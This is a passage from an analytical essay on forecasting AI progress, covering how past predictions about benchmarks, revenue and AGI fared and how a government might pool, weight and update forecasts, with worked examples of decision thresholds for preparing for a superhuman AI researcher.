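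That result is imprecise. A commenter on the institute's report notes that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A different set of 15 problems might easily have produced a score ten percentage points higher or lower. The experts were still far too cautious, since they had expected such a score to take five years.

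Todd (2026) collected more examples in October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most LEAP forecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

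Todd's own forecasts for LEAP also underestimated progress. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes these errors partly to doubts in early 2025 that the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He had also assumed that a score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, whereas steady progress on a logarithmic scale would take it from 10% to 20%.

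Todd's comparison has a bias that he doesn't correct. A question about the end of 2026 can resolve in October only if progress has already passed the forecast, while a forecast that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For instance, his own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of the year might turn out too high. A count made in October will therefore make forecasters look more pessimistic about progress than a count made after every deadline. The bias doesn't affect the questions about the end of 2025, where several forecasts were also too low.

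Crowds on Metaculus have a more mixed record. Metaculus found that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, and disputed a claim that its answers to yes-or-no questions were close to chance. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Its author presented the conclusions as personal views. Raising every forecast on the assumption that people underestimate AI would therefore have made some of them worse.

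The 2016 AI Impacts survey provides a longer test. It asked 352 researchers about 32 specific achievements, such as folding laundry and writing high-school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts in 2023 and concluded that the researchers had neither underestimated nor exaggerated progress overall. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall result, and in 2023 AI could write essays but could not fold laundry. Grace and colleagues see signs in the surveys that AI researchers are not accurate across the range of questions they answer. The average of their forecasts could still be useful even if many individual dates are poor.

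### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough dated detail to check before its main events are due. Lifland and colleagues, who estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as predicted, were partly grading their own work, because two of them had also written the scenario. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and notes that it even underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

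At a constant 70–90% of the scenario's speed, events that it places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. This assumes that the first part of the scenario is a good test of the rest. Most of the predictions that can be checked so far are about better models and growing companies. Getting those right is only limited evidence for the scenario's more unusual claim that automated research will then cause progress to accelerate sharply.

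The grade also depends on the measure, and one overall percentage can't capture errors in opposite directions. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, credits the forecasters with many accurate predictions but concludes from the OpenAI data discussed earlier that they greatly overestimated how long a task AI can do in real research. The same forecasters then erred in the other direction, when their model gave less than a 4% chance to the research speed-up that METR's findings suggested three months later.

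### Mathematical claims awaiting confirmation

Some of the most striking apparent misses should not be counted yet. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The median researcher in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey had not expected AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd thinks the announced result is probably right but says formal validation could take several years.

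Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. If the solution stands, his Brier score will be 0.86. If it fails and AI solves no other such problem by the deadline, his score will be 0.005. Until mathematicians have checked the proof, it is better to report both possible scores and leave the question out of the total. A grader who considers the proof 80% likely to be correct could record a weighted average of 0.69, but that would mix the grader's own forecast into the score.

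How a forecast scores can also depend on the question's wording. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve "or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Substantial help with a proof would satisfy that question, but not one that requires AI to find the solution itself.

Todd also cites hundreds of other open problems that OpenAI says its AI has solved. Even if some of those proofs contain errors, the rest may still show that most forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics. The confirmed results already suggest this, since superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025.

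### Predictions that came due too soon

Public figures have often predicted AI progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. Among the four that missed, Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman said agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was about radiologists.

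Five predictions are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, and the site chooses the most attention-grabbing ones. Some are hard to judge. Musk's claim was clearly false, but nobody specified how many agents would have to do how much work to have "joined the workforce". Todd's summary is more generous to company leaders. He says people would have forecast well by assuming that events the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Stretching a promise of three years by the same factor gives three to nine years, but no one has tested the rule over periods that long.

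In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, said that computers would read scans better than people within five years and that radiologists would no longer be needed. Ten years later the number of radiologists was still growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation, from a June 2026 interview, that cheaper and faster readings led hospitals to order more scans, so they did not need fewer radiologists. For example, if each radiologist can read twice as many scans but hospitals order two and a half times as many, they need 25% more radiologists.

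Hinton also admitted that he hadn't known enough about the job. He had based his picture of it on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. By his account, about a hundred AI systems now have federal approval to interpret scans, so his forecast was more accurate for that task than for the whole job. Anyone forecasting the automation of a job could make the same mistake by testing a machine only on the part that is easiest to score.

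Some forecasts of wider economic change have also been premature. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but that the economic growth, job losses and changes to daily life others expected have yet to appear. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison, however, did not expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. The AI Digest's respondents correctly predicted that public concern about technology would grow, but expected it to reach more than three times its actual level.

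The main exception is AI companies' revenue, which even people with short timelines underestimated. Customers wouldn't pay so much for the products if they didn't find them useful. But revenue can grow fivefold and still be too small to visibly disrupt the whole economy.

### From benchmarks over months to human level over years

Given this record, forecasters have good reason to distrust very low probabilities for benchmark scores in the next year or so, and to start from the recent trend rather than from how hard the test looks. How much to correct a forecast depends on who made it. Todd says his predictions became more accurate after he corrected his early mistakes, and the AI Digest's median was nearly right on two of its five benchmarks. Raising forecasts like these further might make them too high.

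The error in a forecast about a programming benchmark is a poor guide to the error in a forecast about AGI, because AGI requires many abilities that no programming test measures. LEAP's experts thought a 33% score on LiveCodeBench Pro was five years away, and it arrived within about a month, about sixty times sooner. Applying the same factor to their median wait for AGI would shorten it from 24 years to about five months, which even people with very short timelines don't believe.

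How much fast benchmark progress should change a forecast of HLMI depends on what people with long timelines had predicted. Some expected slow progress on benchmarks and were wrong. Others thought machines would pass the tests quickly but remain bad at much of the work people do. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects HLMI to take several decades because he doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to it.

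Suppose a forecaster considers early and late HLMI equally likely, and thinks that gains like those of 2025 and 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if HLMI is close. If the gains had a 20% chance of happening if HLMI is far off, the probability of early HLMI rises to 80% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2)). If that chance was 60% instead, the probability rises only to 57%. Someone who accepts Erdil's view of benchmarks should therefore change their forecast much less than someone who had expected the scores to stall, and should pay more attention to tests on real work.

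In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. This is more evidence that short-range accuracy is little help in choosing whose long-range forecast to trust. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict those 60 days away. But the LEAP panel's date for AGI is about 29 times as far off as 300 days.

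Sarma and colleagues want more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. These would show which groups improve after a mistake and whether people who predict benchmarks well can also predict what AI does in real work. Fewer questions have longer deadlines. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be −4.6 and the experts' −2.4, and if he doesn't, both will be close to zero.

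## Combining forecasts and deciding what to do with them

Track records help a reader decide whom to trust, but the most trusted forecasters still disagree. Anyone who has to act on their forecasts needs a way to combine them, and a reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Restate each forecast as the probability of the same event by the same date, under the same conditions.
2. Group the forecasts that share data, methods or authors.
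3. Give each group a weight.
4. Pool the groups' probabilities into one.
5. Widen the result to allow for mistakes that all the forecasts may share.
6. Update it when new evidence arrives.

### Putting the forecasts on one definition

Suppose a government wants to know the probability that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2030, whatever companies and regulators do before then. It has three forecasts, none of which answers exactly that question. The numbers in this example are invented.

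| Source | Original forecast | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended trend | 72%, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | A slowdown has a 30% chance and would cut the probability to 32%: 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 32 | 60% |
| Expert panel | 20%, for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Such a system could also do AI research, so 20% is a minimum. Add 5 points for the chance that AI masters research first. | 25% |
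| Historical base rate | 12.5%, if present methods can produce such a system at all | There is an 80% chance that they can: 0.8 × 12.5 | 10% |

The adjustments are judgments too, so the government should write them down where others can dispute them. It should also combine forecasters' probabilities for a fixed date rather than the dates they predict. If one forecaster expects 2028 and another 2058, the average is 2043, a year both may consider unlikely.

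Combining forecasts also requires accounting for when each was made. 80,000 Hours compares the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of having arrived. Superforecasters named the late 2040s and leaders of AI companies named 2026, but the superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the leaders in January 2025. Some of that gap is due to the two or three years of progress in between. The government can either adjust an old forecast for what has happened since or give it less weight.

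### Forecasts that share a chart

The average of 60%, 25% and 10% is 31.7%. If two more teams extend the same trend and also get 60%, the average of the five forecasts rises to 43%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Naam points out that well-known charts of an approaching takeoff often use the same concept and data as METR's time horizons. Forecasts that would change if METR found a serious error in its data belong in one group. Three forecasts from that group can still be slightly better than one, because each team chooses its own period and threshold. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.15 independent forecasts by the formula used earlier for language models.

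Some forecasts also share authors. 80,000 Hours lists Samotsvety, a team of especially successful superforecasters, as a separate group. In 2023, Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. But Eli Lifland, one of its leaders, later worked on the AI 2027 forecasts, so anyone who treats the two sources as independent is partly counting his judgment twice.

Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they treat as independent methods. The methods use different inputs, but the people who answer surveys and trade in markets read about the same models and often about each other's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

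The same problem affects investment, which some people read as an implicit forecast. Large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025, while the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. Spending on this scale shows commitment, but the companies doing it are often those predicting AGI soonest. They may also be spending because they fear a competitor will build AGI first, or because they have few other attractive investments.

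Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends, investment and the shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a particular date. The rating for investment seems too high, given the circularity they describe.

### Averaging probabilities or pooling odds

Averaging is one of two common ways to combine probabilities. The other is to convert each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the root that matches the number of forecasts, and convert the result back:

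60%, 25% and 10% are odds of 1.5, 0.333 and 0.111

pooled odds = (1.5 × 0.333 × 0.111)^(1/3) = 0.38

pooled probability = 0.38 ÷ 1.38 = 27.6%

Averaging probabilities is the right method when the forecasts come from models with incompatible assumptions and one of the models is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the probability is 5.5%, which is the average of the two forecasts. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

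Pooled odds work better when each forecaster has weighed a different part of the evidence and none of them is simply right or wrong. If new evidence changes everyone's odds by the same factor, the government can also pool or update first and get the same result. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, which doubles everyone's odds. The three forecasts rise to 75%, 40% and 18%, and pooling them gives 43.3%, the same as doubling the original pooled odds.

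With averages, the order does matter. Averaging the three updated forecasts gives 44.4%, but updating the original average gives 48.1%. The results differ because the evidence also bears on which model is correct. The 60% model gave the new evidence a higher probability than the others did, so its weight should rise from a third to 41%. The 44.4% average omits this change because it keeps the old equal weights.

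Extreme forecasts affect pooled odds much more than they affect an average of the probabilities. If one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it one in a million, the average is 10%, while pooling the odds gives 0.05%. The lower figure makes sense if the second person knows something decisive, but if they are just overconfident, pooling the odds lets one careless answer nearly rule out a serious possibility.

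Pooled odds have usually done a little better than the average on questions that have resolved. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared the methods on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, and pooled odds beat both the average and the median. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the Brier score was 0.130 for pooled odds and 0.138 for the average. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a larger difference, improving the scores to 0.116 and 0.122. Most of these questions had far shorter deadlines than any question about AGI, so the results are only a rough guide.

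For the government's three forecasts, the choice of method changes the answer by about four percentage points. The weights can matter more. If the government gives the trend a weight of 50%, the panel 30% and the base rate 20%, the average rises to 39.5% and the pooled odds give 36.2%. A forecast may deserve more weight if its source has a good record on similar questions, if it uses recent information, or if the published version needed little adjustment. A government that sets the weights before seeing the answer is less likely to choose them to suit the policy it prefers.

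### Allowing for mistakes that everyone shares

Some forecasters push a pooled probability further from 50% by raising its odds to a power. This can help when many people each hold a separate piece of evidence, because each person's forecast alone is too cautious. With a power of 2.5, the government's 27.6% would fall to 8%. On the Metaculus questions, that power barely changed the Brier score and made the logarithmic score worse. The method is a poor choice for AGI forecasts because the forecasters rely on much of the same evidence and could all be wrong together.

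A forecaster can allow for the possibility that its sources share a serious mistake by mixing the pooled forecast with a much vaguer one. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance of such a mistake, it can give the vague forecast a 20% weight.

| Event has happened by the end of | Pooled forecast | Vague forecast | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| 2030 | 28% | 20% | 26% |
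| 2060 | 95% | 60% | 88% |

The figure for 2030 hardly changes, but the chance that the event hasn't happened by 2060 rises from 5% to 12%. The effect is mostly at the edges of the distribution, where forecasts that share a method tend to be too confident. The 20% is a guess, but the AI Futures Project's surprise at METR's findings suggests that it shouldn't be very small.

### Updating on evidence that outsiders cannot check

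Suppose the government is now weighing two models of AI research. In the slow model, AI helps researchers only a little until it can replace them, and a superhuman AI researcher has a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. In the fast model, AI's help keeps growing and the chance is 60%. The government gives the slow model a 60% probability and the fast model 40%, so its overall forecast is 33% (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 60).

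Then a group of independent reviewers reports that AI has greatly sped up one company's research. The government thinks such a report had a 4% chance of appearing if the slow model is right and a 30% chance if the fast model is right. The slow model's new probability is:

(0.6 × 0.04) ÷ (0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.30) = 0.024 ÷ 0.144 = 17%

The overall forecast rises from 33% to 52.5%.

That calculation takes the report at face value. But the company may have removed the evidence behind it, as Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. Infobae notes that the public then has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. Suppose the government sees a 50% chance that the report is uninformative, perhaps because the hidden data misled the reviewers. An uninformative report would have appeared with a probability of 10% under either model. The chance of seeing the report becomes:

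slow model: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07

fast model: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

The slow model's probability is now 34% (0.042 ÷ 0.122), and the overall forecast is 44.5%. Hidden evidence should therefore change the forecast, but by less than the same evidence would if anyone could check it. How much less depends on how far the government trusts the reviewers. If it knows their work well and sees only a 20% chance that the report is uninformative, the slow model's probability falls to 23%. Ignoring the report and leaving that probability at 60% makes sense only if the government is certain that the report is uninformative.

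The decision to hide evidence can also be informative if the company would be more willing to hide it in one case than in the other. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic gave two reasons for the redactions. One was commercial secrecy, which would apply whether the speed-up was large or small. The other was to avoid giving competitors a road map, which would matter more if the speed-up was large. If the company would redact the evidence 90% of the time under the fast model and 60% of the time under the slow one, the probability of the slow model drops from 34% to 26%.

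But Anthropic could also have had the opposite motive. KSL reports that it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a company doing that might prefer to hide signs that its progress was less impressive than it looked. Without a good reason to think one motive was stronger, it is safer to draw no conclusion from the redactions themselves.

The government also has to avoid counting the same information twice. Zvi changed his dates little after METR's report because he had already accounted for what people inside the companies were saying. So the 4% and 30% in the example must be the chances of seeing the report given everything the government already knew.

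Reviewers can make this easier by separating what the public evidence supports from what they believe overall. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the review of Anthropic's February risk report mentioned earlier, addresses what METR would have concluded from Anthropic's published evidence alone. It also explains how it differs from a review based on the risk report as it stood on 27 April. A reader who distrusts private evidence can use the conclusion based on published evidence.

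### Checking where a forecast comes from

Both the weights and the chance that a report is uninformative depend on the source, and financial ties are the most obvious thing to check. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This is a reason to give that score less weight than one from a company without access, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard that was substantially different from the version it released. Outside testers often find lower scores than developers report.

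Beliefs can bias a source as much as money can. They affect who joins the field, as the record of past forecasts showed, and which predictions people publish. In 2015 AI Impacts guessed that a preference for recording short-range predictions made the dates in recorded public statements up to a decade earlier. That is a reason to give more weight to surveys that asked everyone in a group than to statements from people who chose to speak, rather than simply to add ten years to a forecast of 2028. Sceptics can be biased too, since someone known for doubting AI has a reputation to protect.

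Independent reviewers may also depend on the companies they review. According to KSL, METR uses the free access it gets from companies for its own research as well as for evaluations. A company could withdraw that access after an unwelcome report. METR did find that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration, which is some evidence that this dependence has not stopped METR from reporting unwelcome findings.

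Published code and data let others find mistakes, as titotal did with the AI 2027 model. But some companies publish more than others, which can distort conclusions about AI progress overall. Naam used little or no Anthropic data in his critique of the benchmark trend because the company had not released information as detailed as OpenAI's. His critique therefore provides little evidence about Anthropic, where METR found the clearest acceleration.

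Forecasters can also ask what would change their minds. To help settle whether present methods can lead to AGI, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for present methods becomes stronger if the resulting models handle unfamiliar problems and long tasks well, while continued failure despite the extra computing power strengthens the case for a new approach. A forecaster who uses this evidence would give a different date depending on the result.

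These checks apply to RAND as well. Sarma and colleagues assess forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo, and thank both of them, along with the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, for comments on the report. They also recommend more public funding for independent evaluation of AI. That recommendation may be right, but RAND would benefit from it, as they name RAND among the organisations that do some of this work.

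### When a forecast changes what happens

A forecast of AGI, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts. It can attract money and talent that bring AGI closer, or alarm people into slowing it down. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry used the law as a baseline for joint planning, and each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

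A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is half of whatever probability a respected forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance of a slowdown is 30% and the true probability becomes 48%. An accurate forecast p has to allow for its own effect:

p = 0.6 − 0.4 × (p ÷ 2), which gives p = 50%

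In practice, nobody knows how strongly people will react to a forecast, and a warning that people heed will look like a bad one. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by publishing separate probabilities for a world with a slowdown and a world without one.

### RAND's case for scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and requires a lot of preparation, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. Sarma and colleagues want government agencies to plan for early AGI in the same way.

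They also want forecasts to be conditional on policy. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any action would affect that figure. It is more useful to know how a given investment or treaty would change the probability.

Different policies should respond to different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, even before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since research programmes and training take years to produce results. Help for workers can wait until AI measurably affects jobs, but governments need to set up the programmes in advance.

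They suggest using triggers that anyone can observe to decide when to reconsider a plan. One is AI completing multi-week software projects without human help, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would trigger a review of plans that assume AGI is far off.

Both triggers are harder to use than they sound. METR's time horizons, the best-known measure, become unreliable long before they reach several weeks. Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research is about halfway to the second trigger, but leading research may not be the same as substantially automating it. An agency would have to define such terms beforehand, or people who disliked the result could argue that the trigger hadn't been reached.

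Sarma and colleagues are themselves wary of triggers that automatically set a particular policy. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single achievement has caused a dramatic change in policy. They think the right response depends too much on circumstances to fix in advance. This caution is sensible for drastic measures, but an agency that commits to nothing may keep postponing a decision. It could at least commit to a review within a month of a trigger being met.

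### The costs of preparing too early and too late

Many people argue for planning around early dates because preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, their lack of consensus is no reason to board it.

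Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. Money spent on an unlikely scenario isn't available for present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and hold back defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make, so these losses are easier to overlook than a disaster. If any small chance of catastrophe justifies a measure, it can also justify almost unlimited spending.

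The aeroplane comparison leaves out that second set of downsides, because a passenger can usually take another flight. Sarma and colleagues recommend favouring measures that help no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. That is good advice where such measures exist, but some choices depend on the probability, and for those a government has to compare both sets of downsides.

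### Finding the probability at which the choice changes

Suppose the government can wait, make modest preparations or start an emergency programme. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2030, the size of the government's loss depends on which it chose. If it arrives later, the government has time to prepare and loses nothing more. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars. The expected cost of each choice is its cost now plus the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 times the loss.

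| Choice | Cost now | Loss if it arrives by 2030 | Expected cost at 10% | Expected cost at 25% | Expected cost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Modest preparations | 6 | 70 | 13 | 23.5 | 48 |
| Emergency programme | 30 | 20 | 32 | 35 | 42 |

Modest preparations cost $6 billion and reduce the loss by $30 billion, so they are better than waiting when the probability is above 20% (6 ÷ 30). The emergency programme costs $24 billion more than modest preparations and reduces the loss by a further $50 billion, so it is the best choice above 48% (24 ÷ 50).

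Modest preparations are therefore the best choice for every probability between 20% and 48%. That range includes the pooled odds of 27.6%, the average of 31.7% and the weighted versions of both, so choosing among them doesn't change the government's decision. How far the government trusts the reviewers' report does change it. Taken at face value, the report raised the forecast to 52.5%, which favours the emergency programme. With the allowance for hidden evidence, the forecast was 44.5%, which favours modest preparations.

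In that position, the government has reason to pay for an audit to find out whether the report is informative. Given that the report appeared, the chance that it is informative is 59% (0.072 ÷ 0.122). If the audit confirmed this, the government would switch to the emergency programme and reduce its expected cost from $42.75 billion to $40.5 billion. If the audit found the report uninformative, the government would keep its modest preparations. The audit is therefore worth up to about $1.3 billion (0.59 × 2.25), provided it is quick. If the forecast were 30% and no foreseeable evidence could move it above 48% or below 20%, the audit would be worth nothing to this decision.

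The decision depends on the costs as much as on the forecast. If modest preparations also did $3 billion of harm by discouraging useful research, they would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 30%. The pooled odds would then favour waiting while the average would favour preparing, so the choice of pooling method would change the decision.

Preparations also have to be ready in time. Suppose they take two years, and a third of the 27.6% probability falls within those two years. The chance that they could help is then only 18.4%, and they would save an expected $5.5 billion, less than the $6 billion they cost. A very early date can therefore weaken the case for a slow programme, and the government would do better to look for something smaller that it could finish within months.
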